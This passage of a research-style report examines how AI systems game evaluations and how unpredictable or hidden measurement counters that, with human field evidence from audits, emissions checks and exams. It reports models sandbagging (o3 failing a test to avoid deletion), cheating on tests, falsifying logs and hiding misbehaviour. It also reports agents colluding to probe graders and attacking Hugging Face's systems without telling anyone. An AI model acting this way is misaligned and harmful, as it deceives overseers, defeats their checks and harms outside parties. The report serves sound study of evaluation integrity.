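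Noise raised the scores of both password-locked models that Tice and colleagues tried, but whether it works may depend on how researchers trained the model to sandbag. It's hard to know which kind of training best resembles sandbagging that a model develops by itself. A large rise in score under noise is therefore good evidence of hidden ability, at least when guessing can't explain it, but the lack of a rise is only weak evidence that a model isn't sandbagging.

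### Scoring every rewording

A system can also lower a score by rewording content without changing its meaning. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm*, studied this problem in recommender systems, which choose the posts and videos people see online. Regulators in the UK and the EU increasingly want evidence that these systems limit harmful content. Suppose an auditor runs a detector on each recommended post and requires an average score of no more than 0.20. If one version of a harmful post scores 0.95 and a reworded version scores 0.15, the platform can pass the audit by showing only the reworded version.

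Burnat and Davidson propose that the auditor first group together all versions with the same meaning, and then give every version the highest score in its group. Both versions of the harmful post now score 0.95, so rewording no longer helps. If the top score in every harmful group is at least α, each harmful recommendation adds at least α to the total. The harmful share of recommendations, H, therefore has a limit that depends only on the average score, M:

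$$H \le \frac{M}{\alpha}$$

With α = 0.85 and an average score of 0.20, at most 23.5% of recommendations can be harmful.

The rule was tested on 500 simulated catalogues, each with five harmless groups and five harmful ones. Every harmful group contained a version that the detector scored high and another that it scored low. The simulated platform chose the mix that brought it the most engagement within the limit of 0.20. When the auditor scored each version separately, the platform recommended only harmful content, so mean harmful exposure was 1.00. When the auditor used the highest score in each group, mean harmful exposure fell to 0.116. The platform's engagement also fell, from 0.887 to 0.684, so a real platform would have a reason to resist the change.

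In this simulation, Burnat and Davidson defined both versions in a group as equally harmful, simulated the detector's scores, and audited no live system. The result shows how much rewording can distort an audit under these assumptions, but it doesn't estimate how much harm the rule would prevent on a real platform.

An auditor could instead pick one version from the group at random and use its score. Over many recommendations, this is equivalent to using the group's average, which would be 0.55 for versions scoring 0.95 and 0.15. Burnat and Davidson also tested the average, which gave a mean harmful exposure of 0.266. Picking a version at random would therefore have prevented most of the gaming, but taking the highest score prevented more.

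The guarantee fails if the platform finds a rewording that the auditor didn't list, or if a group mixes harmful and harmless content. It also becomes useless if the detector misses every version of some harmful post. For example, if the top score in one harmful group is only 0.05, the bound at an average score of 0.20 is 4, but exposure can never exceed 1.

The same idea could work for a language model's answers. A judge could score several paraphrases of an answer and keep the lowest score, which would remove credit that depends on a particular wording. A false claim that convinces the judge in every paraphrase would still earn credit.

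### Averaging over the randomness

Computer scientists have seen random defences fail in image recognition. An attacker can often make a classifier mislabel an image, such as by calling a panda a gibbon, with changes too slight for people to notice. Attackers usually find these changes by calculating which pixel adjustments most increase the classifier's error. Some defences therefore resized the image at random, or randomly switched off parts of the network, so that an attack designed for one random draw would fail on the next.

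Athalye, Carlini and Wagner showed in 2018, in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, that an attacker can get round this by optimising the average. If r is the random draw and M_r(x) is how well input x does under it, the attacker makes n draws of their own and looks for the x that maximises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} M_{r_i}(x) \approx E_r[M_r(x)]$$

An attacker has to know how a randomised defence makes its draws, but not which draw it will make next. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference. Seven of them, some randomised and some not, made the attacker's calculation harder without removing the underlying weakness. The team's attacks broke six of these completely and the seventh partially.

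Researchers can miss this problem if they test a randomised defence only against attacks designed for a different system. *An Empirical Investigation of Randomized Defenses against Adversarial Attacks* (Potdevin, Nowotka and Ganesh, 2019) proposed a useful measure of how random a defence is, the share of attacks that fool at least a given fraction of its random variants. But it defined attacks as those built against the original, undefended network, so a defence could do well on this measure and still fail against an attacker who averages over its variants.

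An AI system can game a randomised test by optimising for its average score across the random draws only if the draws share a weakness. An evaluator who picks graders at random is therefore vulnerable to the same shared errors as one who uses a panel.

Blind selection during training does this averaging automatically. After training, a system can still average if it can submit many attempts and see the scores, or practise on its own copy of the graders. This is easier when a grader's weights are public.

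A system gets only one try if the evaluator draws the graders at random after the system has answered, returns no score, and uses graders the system can't copy. The system then has to rely on its existing assumptions about what the graders have in common.

More tries help the system if one success is enough, but hurt it if it has to pass every check. A trick that works on one draw in ten will succeed at least once in ten tries 65% of the time, whereas a trick that works on nine draws in ten will pass all ten checks only 35% of the time. With noise injection, more draws make sandbagging harder, because the model's score has to stay low on every draw. Tice and colleagues found that the best score kept rising as they increased the number of draws to 100.

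Developers run many copies of a model and train new models on records of what earlier ones did. If those records include the scores, the next model can learn from every copy's try, even if each copy got only one.

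## Observation: gaming found in the training and testing of leading models

Some models act on beliefs about a grader that researchers have implanted in them, but this doesn't show how often leading models form such beliefs on their own. To find out, developers and outside evaluators have examined records of real training runs and tests.

### Reasoning about graders in o3's training

*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026), a joint post by Apollo Research and OpenAI, defines metagaming in AI models as reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the story a task presents. The word comes from tabletop games, where it means using knowledge from outside the game to choose a move inside it. For example, a model that is fixing a bug might wonder whether hidden tests will run after it submits, although the task mentions none. This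 reasoning counts as metagaming even if the model is wrong about the grader or never decides whether it is in training, in a test or in real use.

Researchers studied part of the reinforcement learning that made OpenAI's o3 more capable, before any safety training, and used an automatic monitor to label the model's written reasoning. On alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, the share of responses in which the model voiced suspicion of such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, though OpenAI wasn't training it on tests of this kind. The share stayed at zero on difficult engineering tasks. Metagaming in the broader sense rose on both kinds of task.

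In one test, which tempts the model to falsify readings in a log, metagaming rose steadily while the length of the reasoning hardly changed, so longer reasoning alone does not explain the rise.

The most informative comparison used two versions of a question-and-answer test, and in both the model was told that it was being evaluated. In one version, a score above a threshold would block the model's deployment, and in the other, a score below it would. Reasoning about the evaluation increased over training only in the first version, where the model had a reason to do badly on purpose, so being told about an evaluation can't alone explain the increase.

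The model's behaviour did not improve as its metagaming increased. In another test, the model fills in a private survey about its wishes for future upgrades and then has to give a safety board a copy of its answers. During training, it reasoned more and more about who might check the copy, but it falsified the copy about as often at the end as at the start. Schoen and Nitishinskaya also found no sign of a malicious persona, and the rate of successful cheating in the training tasks stayed very low.

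Later alignment training had mixed effects. Between the last checkpoint Schoen and Nitishinskaya studied and the released o3, metagaming on an impossible coding task fell only from 62.1% to 58.3% of responses. On the question-and-answer test, it rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, while misaligned behaviour rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. On the log test, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% and misaligned behaviour from 95.2% to 0.7%. The model may have stopped thinking about graders on the log test, or it may only have stopped writing those thoughts down. Schoen and Nitishinskaya say they can't yet tell which.

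Metagaming is rare in ordinary use. Reviewers confirmed it in about 0.01% of a sample of OpenAI's internal conversations with Codex, its coding agent, and in about 0.03% of a sample of ChatGPT's replies. The two rates can't be compared because they come from different models and count different things. Both are probably too low, because reviewers saw only the cases that a filter had flagged. But even if the undercount is large, the true rates would still be far below those in the alignment tests, which put the model in situations where thinking about a grader is useful.

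### Have researchers over-read the transcripts?

One critic of this work objects that the phrase "outside the story" has no clear meaning for a model that sees only text. One person might set a coding task without thinking about grading, while another sends almost the same words and wants the model to consider how its work will be graded. Thinking about the grader is metagaming in the first case but not in the second. To tell which case it is in, the model has to infer what the writer intended, which already takes it outside the story.

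The critic's main example is a transcript, published by Schoen and Nitishinskaya, of the late checkpoint answering a question from a benchmark of situational awareness, meaning a model's knowledge of what it is and what is happening to it. The question asks whether some text is part of a process by which developers oversee the model's behaviour. This is ambiguous, since anyone can run a benchmark on a model. The checkpoint tried to recall the dataset to work out what the question's author meant. The critic had to do much the same, looking up the paper behind the benchmark to find the expected answer, and the strategy hardly seems sinister.

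The researchers replied that they had included this transcript because it is hard to interpret, and that they had called metagaming harmless in itself. Other examples are clearer. In the survey test, the checkpoint noted that nobody could check its answers, considered lying, and then cited the risk that a hidden evaluation might compare the two copies. In another response to the same test, it wrote that "we only care about grade for this conversation". The researchers accepted that the concept needs a tighter definition. They also pointed to the experiments with implanted beliefs, and the critic agreed that models adapt to what they think a grader wants.

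The criticism is persuasive about single transcripts and absolute rates, since a figure such as 62.1% depends on how the labeller classifies borderline cases. It is weaker against the trends, because the researchers used the same labelling for early and late checkpoints and for both versions of the question-and-answer test. The labelling could still have become less accurate as training went on, since the model came to use words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" for its graders, which the researchers found only after a lot of manual reading. But a labeller that misses such words will undercount metagaming late in training, so the true increase would be larger than the measured one.

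The two sides also disagree about how often models cheat in everyday use. The critic works with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol almost every day and has never caught it cheating. The critic suspects that models behave differently when a task looks likely to be graded. Others report regular cheating in ordinary programming, especially when they leave agents alone with long, hard tasks. Both could be right if a long unattended task with a clear end point looks more like a graded one. Researchers could test this by giving a model the same work twice, once as a conversation and once with a visible score.

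### Awareness that models do not write down

Anthropic examined the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8 for awareness of graders that the model didn't express in writing. It found signs of unprompted grader awareness in about 5% of the training episodes it sampled, according to *New Claude Opus 4.8*, a summary of the model's system card (the report a developer publishes on a new model's abilities and risks). Sometimes the model's written reasoning showed no trace of this awareness. The 5% figure is less meaningful if the method for reading internal activity often detects awareness that isn't there.

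The model also wrote about its graders more often as training went on. The wiki entry *Claude Opus 4.8* reports that this did not lead to worse outward behaviour, but that Anthropic thought it could complicate future training. This increase may mean that the model is working to look successful rather than to succeed.

Counting a model's written comments about being tested can overstate or understate how often it recognises a test. In Anthropic's automated audit, Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier and more capable model, made about 30% more of these comments than Claude Opus 4.6 did. *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on Mythos, reports that Anthropic attributed most of the increase to more refusals and a new way of wording them. Yet the review *Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that Mythos also behaved as if it recognised a test when its written reasoning showed no sign of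 this. Mowshowitz's review *Claude Opus 4.8* notes that two of Anthropic's measures gave conflicting results on whether that model's stated awareness of being tested had risen.

Some of the disagreement may come from the evaluators. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8’s system card* argues that Anthropic underestimated the model's awareness of being evaluated, and notes that most of the evaluators were models from the same family. Their agreement may reflect shared assumptions, so this health metric may also be affected by shared error.

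The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports the highest rate so far in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). In its tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Considering a possibility is weaker than believing it, and the figure is hard to interpret without the rate in real use. If the model has the same suspicion in nearly every real conversation, the suspicion doesn't help it tell tests from real use. If the suspicion is rare in real use, good behaviour in the tests is weak evidence of how the model will behave elsewhere.

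For Opus 4.8 there is an estimate of how well a model can tell them apart. AISI found that it distinguished real from synthetic deployment data with 79% accuracy, according to *New Claude Opus 4.8*. This can be put into the deployment game described earlier, in which a misaligned system has to comply in n tests and gets a payoff of 1 if it then defects in real use. Suppose the system judges each situation correctly with probability a, makes its errors independently, always complies when it suspects a test, and defects with probability p when it thinks the situation is real. Its expected payoff is

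$$a\,p\,\bigl(1-(1-a)\,p\bigr)^{n}$$

At a = 0.79, the best payoff is 0.62 after one test and 0.15 after nine, compared with 0.25 and 0.04 for a system that can only guess. Partial recognition therefore makes a single test much less effective, but a series of tests still catches most defection if the system's mistakes are independent. A system that recognises one test will probably recognise others that the same team built from the same template, so nine such tests may catch little more than one. Nobody has shown Opus 4.8 using such a strategy, so the calculation shows only how much recognition would matter if a model did.

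### Pushing a score up

METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is the length of software task, in hours of work for a skilled person, at which the model succeeds half the time. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. Cheating here means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. On one task, the model used its intermediate submissions to learn about a hidden test suite. On another, it obtained hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

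In the first case, the hidden tests leaked within a single attempt, much faster than a leaderboard leaks information to developers over successive rounds.

The cheating made the measurement almost useless. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
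| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the reliable range |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure can understate the model's ability, because it might have been able to solve the task honestly, while counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding these attempts removes the only data on several of the longest tasks, which are the most informative ones for a strong model. METR doesn't regard any of the figures as a robust measurement. It instead relied on the long-term trend and on other benchmark results, which OpenAI supplied, to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

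METR was partly reassured because the misbehaviour was open and OpenAI had noticed and reported it, which suggested that OpenAI would probably also detect more worrying tendencies. But METR added that a future model with a much cleaner record could be more worrying, since it might have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI had already reported incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. An improvement in a health metric that counts detected misbehaviour could therefore mean either that the model misbehaves less or that it hides its misbehaviour better.

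METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its post. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but that the public shouldn't treat the arrangement as formal oversight.

Every frontier model that AISI examined tried to cheat on its cybersecurity tests, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain’s safety institute tried to cheat*. AISI says that training techniques, including alignment training, have a large effect on this behaviour, so greater ability alone doesn't explain it. AISI treats its counts as lower bounds because its monitor may miss some attempts. One test was impossible to solve because AISI had misconfigured it. A model persisted to the point of trying to reach the institute's evaluation systems from outside, which set off a security alert but did no damage.

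### Pushing a score down

A model may also have a reason to do worse than it can. The clearest example among leading models comes from the question-and-answer test for o3. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy think tank IAPS, describes one case in which o3 took a chemistry test after finding a note that high-scoring models would be deleted. It worked out the right answers and then submitted a failing set, although nobody had told it to preserve itself. The experimenters had planted the note, so this is evidence of what o3 does when it meets such an incentive, not of how often it meets one. Even with the incentive in place, the released model misbehaved in only 10.8% of responses.

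Anthropic has described a subtler case, in which a Claude Mythos model submitted a worse answer than it could have because a perfect one would look suspicious. The model seems to have treated accuracy and plausibility as two separate metrics, and gave up a little accuracy to make the answer more plausible and keep most of the credit.

Evaluators who look for suspiciously high scores can miss this kind of gaming. If they investigate every score above 95%, a system that knows this and has a stolen answer key can aim for 93%. Noise-injection tests for sandbagging might not help, because the system is overstating its ability as well as holding back. A fresh question on the same subject would be a better check, since the stolen key doesn't cover it. One episode can't show how common this behaviour is, and skilful cases are hard to detect because the scores look ordinary.

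### The July 2026 incident: what the agents believed

The most extensive record of AI systems investigating a grader comes from July 2026, when OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a computer security benchmark. Each agent had to use one specified flaw in a target program to obtain a secret piece of data, called a flag. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) covers the events of 7 to 13 July. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt at Redwood Research.

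The benchmark's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks were accidentally impossible, because nobody can get the flag through the specified flaw. It can be hard to establish whether a flaw is usable. Agents given these tasks could not pass honestly, and many began looking for ways to cheat.

OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. By 13 July they had sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files. About 95% of the agents involved in the later attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and about 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

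Within hours, the group of agents had worked out how to derive the flag for any task without using the specified flaw. They could have submitted these flags and received full marks. Most held back because they believed the grader checked both whether the flag was correct and whether the agent had obtained it in the intended way. They expected another model to judge the latter by reading the record of their actions.

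They were right about the first check, but OpenAI wasn't running the second, although the task instructions said that other approaches would fail and the agents had read about a check of this kind in the benchmark's paper. Their belief in the second check still shaped their behaviour for days. Agents who had seen a derived flag described themselves as "poisoned", because they thought its appearance in their record would disqualify them even if they later found a legitimate route. Some warned newcomers not to look at derived flags.

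The group then spent much of its effort trying to get past a check that did not exist. One agent gave out hundreds of assignments, mostly on how to make an illegitimate flag look legitimate. The agents considered replacing their targets with solvable ones, changing the records of their actions, and interfering with the grading itself. At least 20% of the agents whose transcripts Wijk and colleagues examined showed a clear interest in tampering with those records, and about 7% of the transcripts contained falsified entries, all apparently small tests. Where agents explained why they wanted to tamper, they aimed to fool the automatic grader, not OpenAI's staff. By 13 July they had not found a general way past the grader.

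Some agents gave up their own chances of success to help the group. An agent's run ended when it submitted an answer, so it couldn't see how the grader treated the submission, but other agents could learn something from it. The group recruited agents that had little time left, or that considered themselves poisoned, for experiments that would probably ruin their own tasks. One agent with plenty of time left worried about the waste, then decided that its chances were already close to zero.

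### The attack on Hugging Face

The agents turned to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for records of other ExploitGym runs that might reveal how the grader scored them. About 700 agents joined an attack on the company's systems on 11 July. They included over 90% of the 533 agents that had been in contact with the group for at least four hours before the attack began.

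Wijk and colleagues had AI agents read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour and label the reasons each one gave. An agent could have several:

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the grader, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
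| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| A way to reset the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The grader was the main motive for about 60 of the 100, and solutions or other agents' records were the main motive for about 30. These motives are hard to separate because an agent might want the records to learn about the grader. Many had no definite plan and just hoped to find something useful to the group.

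The agents generally knew that the attack was outside their task. Some had ethical doubts and a few limited what they did, but doubts rarely stopped them. One reasoned that the attack was out of scope, but that it should continue because its task was impossible and its peers were taking part. Wijk and colleagues found only three to six agents in all the transcripts that considered telling a human about the misconduct, and none that tried.

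The agents gained access to private data but apparently learned nothing that helped them fool the grader. Many of their runs ended at the same moment early on 12 July, and the investigators couldn't establish why. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July.

### How far the evidence goes

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report, but they state that it removed nothing that mattered to their conclusions, except where noted. They did not accept payment, although OpenAI gave them about $400,000 worth of free use of its models for the analysis.

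They needed it because they had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the incident, did most of the reading. The investigators found that it made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them. They also didn't have time to check the labels in the table of motives carefully. The figure of 97 is therefore good evidence that interest in the grader was widespread, but it isn't a precise measurement.

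The selection of transcripts is a more basic limit. OpenAI supplied records that matched searches for contact with the message board or for signs of the intrusion. These records cover the agents that joined the group in detail, but include almost nothing about the tens of thousands that OpenAI launched alongside them. The investigation also had no comparison group in which all the tasks were possible, the agents couldn't communicate, or the instructions described the grader accurately. It therefore can't show how much impossible tasks, communication between agents and inaccurate instructions each contributed to the behaviour. It also didn't cover how training had produced the behaviour, though one OpenAI researcher noted that the agents had learned to collaborate in certain settings.

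The evidence about beliefs is stronger, because the agents discussed the supposed second check with one another at length and organised days of work around it. They formed this false belief by reading, whereas Højmark and colleagues implanted such beliefs in their experiments.

### A check that deters and provokes

The grader in this incident was fixed and made a single check, so neither randomised measurement nor an ensemble was involved. But the agents thought they faced two graders that worked differently, and they didn't know the details of the second, which is close to the situation both defences are meant to create.

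The imagined check was an effective deterrent. Agents that had the right answer didn't submit it, even though it would have fooled one grader, because they expected a second grader to check where it came from. This belief survived partly because the agents couldn't see their scores. If one of them had submitted a derived flag and reported full marks, the whole group would have known that doing so was safe. This supports withholding scores from a system that might probe its grader.

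The deterrent may only have delayed the agents. Wijk and colleagues didn't study what the agents finally submitted, and many runs ended before the agents could choose. One agent that was about to submit seems to have decided that the derived flag was good enough. That would make sense, because an agent with an impossible task and no time left loses nothing by submitting it.

While they still had time, uncertainty gave the agents a reason to investigate. Let q be the probability that an agent assigns to the second check. If it submits a derived flag now, it passes with probability 1 − q. Suppose it can first spend effort c, measured in passes, on research that has a probability s of revealing a way past the check, and can still submit the flag if the research fails. The research is worthwhile if

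$$s + (1-s)(1-q) - c > 1 - q, \qquad \text{that is, if } sq > c$$

The more firmly the agent believes in the check, the larger q becomes and the more the agent gains from studying the grader, even though the same belief stops it from submitting. An evaluator can counter this incentive only by making a way past the check harder to find, or by making the search use more of the agent's resources, not by making the check seem more certain.

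Sharing results greatly increases the incentive to experiment. To illustrate, suppose q = 0.9 and s = 0.01. An experiment is then worth 0.009 passes to a single agent, but 10.8 passes to a group of 1,200 agents in the same position who can all use the result. An agent that ruins its own run for the experiment gives up the 0.1 passes it could expect from submitting its derived flag. That is more than the experiment is worth to the agent alone, but far less than it is worth to the group, so an agent that cares about its peers, as many of these seemed to, would readily make the sacrifice.

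Communication also invalidates the assumption in random testing that a system which has seen one draw knows little about the others. Suppose an evaluator randomly assigns each agent one of ten graders. An agent that can find out only about its own grader learns about a tenth of the pool, but fifty agents that share what they find will on average cover 9.9 of the ten. On the agents' message board, more than 50 agents had joined within a few hours of the first message. Drawing a new grader for each answer would still keep an agent from knowing which grader it will face next, but the group would know the pool and could look for a trick that works on every grader.

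Evaluators who rely on hidden or random graders therefore have to keep copies of a model from communicating, and treat this separation as part of the measurement. Staggering the runs doesn't help if later agents can read messages left by earlier ones. In this incident, one agent passed its notes to a newer agent that had the same task and much more time.

Accurate publication would have removed the reason to investigate, but the agents would also have learned that a derived flag was enough. With a grader this weak, they would have cheated faster and quite possibly attacked no one else. A real second check, published in full and able to withstand agents who knew how it worked, would have been better than this grader with or without accurate publication.

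Repairing the tasks would probably have helped more than any change to the grader. An agent that can't pass honestly loses nothing by putting all its effort into gaming the grader, so an evaluator who overlooks a broken task accidentally gives it a reason to do so. AISI's misconfigured test had the same effect on a single model. An evaluator who can't identify every broken task in advance can still give credit for a well-supported report that a task is impossible. In *ImpossibleBench*, letting models stop and ask for a human greatly reduced cheating by some of them. An agent might also game the credit for these reports by skipping a hard task and calling it impossible, so the evaluator would have to check a sample of them.

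## Field evidence: audits, school exams and vehicle emissions

Nobody has tested at scale whether unpredictable measurement stops a measurement-aware AI system from gaming its metrics over months or years. Governments have tried unpredictable measurement on officials, factories, traders and drivers, sometimes in randomised trials. Decades of evidence about gaming also come from schools and carmakers. People differ from AI systems in what deters them and how they learn, so not all of this evidence applies to AI.

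### Making an audit certain

Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, studied 608 Indonesian villages that were about to surface a dirt road with public money. Each village normally had about a 4% chance of a government audit. Olken randomly chose 283 of the villages, in groups, whose officials learned before building began that an audit was certain.

Olken measured theft with a second metric that the officials weren't expecting. Engineers dug ten sample holes in each finished road to estimate how much sand, rock and gravel it contained, and surveyors collected local prices and wages. Nobody told the villagers about this survey in advance. The gap between reported and estimated cost was 19.2 percentage points in the audited villages and 27.7 in the others, a difference of about 30%. For the roads alone, the estimated effect ranged from 4.8 to 8.5 points depending on the statistical method.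 When Olken included related works such as culverts and retaining walls, it stayed close to nine points.

The threat of an audit seems to have caused the fall, because villages that auditors visited during construction did no better than villages they visited only afterwards. But why did so much money still go missing when an audit was certain? Suppose that stealing is worth b to an official, that auditors come with probability q, that an audit leads to punishment with probability d, and that the punishment costs the official F. The official is deterred if

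$$q\,d\,F > b$$

Raising q from 0.04 to 1 multiplies the expected punishment by 25, but it may still be small if d is low. If only one audit in twenty led to punishment, F would have to be more than 20 times b even with an audit in every village. Olken's auditors found problems in 90% of villages, but these were mostly procedural faults, such as missing receipts, and the evidence was rarely good enough for a prosecution. Manheim argues more generally that law enforcement works less well when people often avoid punishment or find technical ways to escape blame.

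Audits had the largest effect in villages where the head faced an election within two years and so had more to lose. Olken estimated that audits reduced missing spending there to about 6%.

Some of the corruption may also have moved to hiring, which the auditors did not check. Audits made relatives of the project's head 14 percentage points more likely to get paid work on the road, while the average household's chance was 30%. Olken found some evidence that officials hired relatives as a substitute for theft, rather than because they trusted them to work hard.

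Olken's audits were announced and certain, so the experiment shows the effect of a higher chance of detection but not the effect of surprise. Olken suggests that auditing a quarter or half of the villages might have achieved most of the benefit, but didn't test this.

### Changing who picks the auditor

In the Indian state of Gujarat, highly polluting plants must submit a yearly report from a private auditor. The plants used to choose and pay these auditors themselves, at an average price of about 24,000 rupees, well below the cost of taking all the required measurements. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system on 473 plants over two years. For a random half of the plants, they made four changes:

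- they assigned the auditor at random;
- they paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool;
- independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the auditor's readings, without announcing their visits;
- in the second year, the auditor's pay depended on how closely the readings matched the rechecks.

Under the old system, the audit reports were largely false. For particulates, an air pollutant, auditors reported 93% of plants within the legal limit, but rechecks found 59% above it. The auditors also avoided making the plants look too clean, placing 73% of readings between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself. Only 19% of the rechecked readings fell in that range. An evaluator could look for similar bunching in AI scores as a sign of the same caution.

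The new system made auditors about 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. In response, plants cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts, probably because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for them. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed.

The four changes were made together, so the trial can't show how much of the effect came from random assignment. Duflo and colleagues doubt that any of them would have worked well alone. For instance, with random assignment but the old fee, auditors still couldn't have afforded to take proper measurements. There is weaker evidence about two of the other changes. Reported pollution at the treated plants jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when accuracy pay began, but there was no jump at the other plants. Auditors whose readings had recently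 been rechecked also became more accurate at plants outside the scheme, presumably because they thought rechecks might happen there too.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported higher pollution under the new one, so the improvement didn't depend on attracting more honest firms. Random assignment clearly stopped plants from shopping for a lenient auditor. A regulator could have done much the same by assigning auditors from a fixed list, so this is better evidence for independent graders than for unpredictable ones. The finding is relevant to AI developers, who often choose their outside evaluators and control what they can see.

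### Changing only the predictability

Two other trials varied predictability directly. Chile bans the sale of hake, a popular fish, each September while it breeds. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak (*Slippery Fish*, 2022) had inspectors visit street markets on a fixed weekly schedule in some areas and on randomly varied days in others. A vendor caught selling hake lost the fish and paid a $200 fine, about two weeks' earnings. The researchers sent people posing as shoppers to find out which vendors were still selling it.

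Unpredictable inspections cut the share of stalls selling hake by 19 percentage points compared with uninspected markets. Predictable inspections cut it by only 6 points, which could have been chance. The difference between the two schedules was statistically significant (p = 0.036). Vendors who knew the schedule could sell on other days or in other markets.

Vendors also learned to beat the inspections. Some hid the hake in a cooler behind the stall. Others put fresh fish on ice and said they had bought it in August, before the ban, and inspectors tended to accept this. Inspections reduced open sales of fresh hake by 18 percentage points but all hake sales by only 13, and the 13-point reduction was not statistically significant. A regulator who counted only fresh hake sold openly would have overestimated the benefit.

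Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak argue that frequent inspections can backfire because vendors learn more about the inspectors' habits from each visit. Sales did fall more in markets with less frequent visits, by 16 points against 7, but this difference could easily be chance (p = 0.28). The idea matches the theory of leakage, in which the developer learns faster when each round draws more tests, but the trial is only weak evidence for it.

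*The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources* (Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues, 2019) compared drunk-driving checkpoints in Rajasthan that stayed at the best location with ones that rotated among three locations. Rotating checkpoints reduced night-time accidents by 17% and night-time deaths by 25%, while fixed checkpoints had no significant effect. As with the fish vendors, part of the advantage is wider coverage. Drivers can avoid one known checkpoint by taking another road, but with rotation they risk being stopped on any of the three roads, and this takes no more police. The theory predicts the same benefit from drawing metrics at random when there isn't the capacity to run them all.

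### A second exam with nothing riding on it

School exams provide the longest record of people gaming a metric they know. In Lazear's model, students who are told the questions in advance learn only the answers to those questions. Real schools rarely know the exact questions, but they know the usual format and topics and can drill pupils on them.

In the early 1990s Kentucky introduced a state test and began rewarding or sanctioning schools based on the results. According to Education Week (2008), fourth-grade reading scores rose sharply on the state test between 1992 and 1994 but fell slightly on the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP). The education researcher Daniel Koretz called the state gains "bogus". Mathematics scores rose on both tests, but the NAEP gains were about a quarter as large and were typical of other states.

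NAEP can detect this kind of inflation because schools have almost no reason to prepare for it. It tests a sample of pupils, gives each of them only some of the questions, and produces no scores for individual pupils or schools. Suppose pupils' real grasp of the subject improves by Δq, and coaching or cheating adds Δg to the high-stakes score. If the low-stakes test picks up a share a of the real improvement, then

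$$\Delta_{\text{high}} = \Delta q + \Delta g, \qquad \Delta_{\text{low}} = a\,\Delta q, \qquad \Delta g = \Delta_{\text{high}} - \frac{\Delta_{\text{low}}}{a}$$

If both tests cover the same material equally well, a is 1, and three-quarters of Kentucky's mathematics gain was inflation. But the state test may have covered topics that NAEP didn't. If NAEP measured only half of the real improvement, inflation was half of the gain. There was no inflation only if NAEP missed three-quarters of the real improvement. Pupils may also try less hard on a test that doesn't count, but this affects the comparison only if their effort changes from year to year.

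Comparing pupils' results on reused and new questions within Kentucky's own test avoids the problem of different coverage. Schools with large gains tended to have a bigger gap between the two, which suggests that teachers had coached pupils on the old questions. Evaluators of AI systems make the same comparison when they replace a benchmark's questions to look for memorisation.

Texas had a similar dispute over its state test, on which scores had risen dramatically. *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) compared those gains with the state's NAEP results. Texas fourth-graders had improved more in mathematics on NAEP than pupils nationally, but less than they had on the state test. An earlier report from RAND, which also published this one, had praised Texas for its progress on NAEP, and Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* describes the conflict between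 the two. A second metric can therefore reveal inflated scores without settling how much real progress there was.

*Source of Lake Wobegon* argues that the evidence that high stakes cause score inflation is thin and relies heavily on one study of an unnamed school district with unnamed tests. In that study, the district replaced its mathematics test and scores fell by about half a school year, then recovered over the next few years. When the researchers gave pupils the old test again, scores were about half a year lower than when it had counted. The paper also objects to researchers who rule out deliberate cheating by teachers. Coaching and cheating would both produce this pattern. The distinction matters for the remedy because better security stops stolen answers but not narrow teaching.

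A second metric can be a survey instead of another test. In the 2000s, English hospitals had a target for seeing emergency patients within four hours. Thomas and Uminsky (2020) report in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* that hospitals officially met it for 90% of patients, but only 69% of patients in a survey said they had been seen in that time. Some hospitals had kept patients waiting in ambulances outside. Patients may misremember their waits, but unlike the hospitals, they had no target to meet.

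An AI developer could similarly keep a benchmark that it never trains on, publishes or uses to choose between models. This would help detect score inflation caused by the developer or by blind selection. It would be less reliable with a measurement-aware model, because such a model's behaviour would depend on whether it believes the result has consequences.

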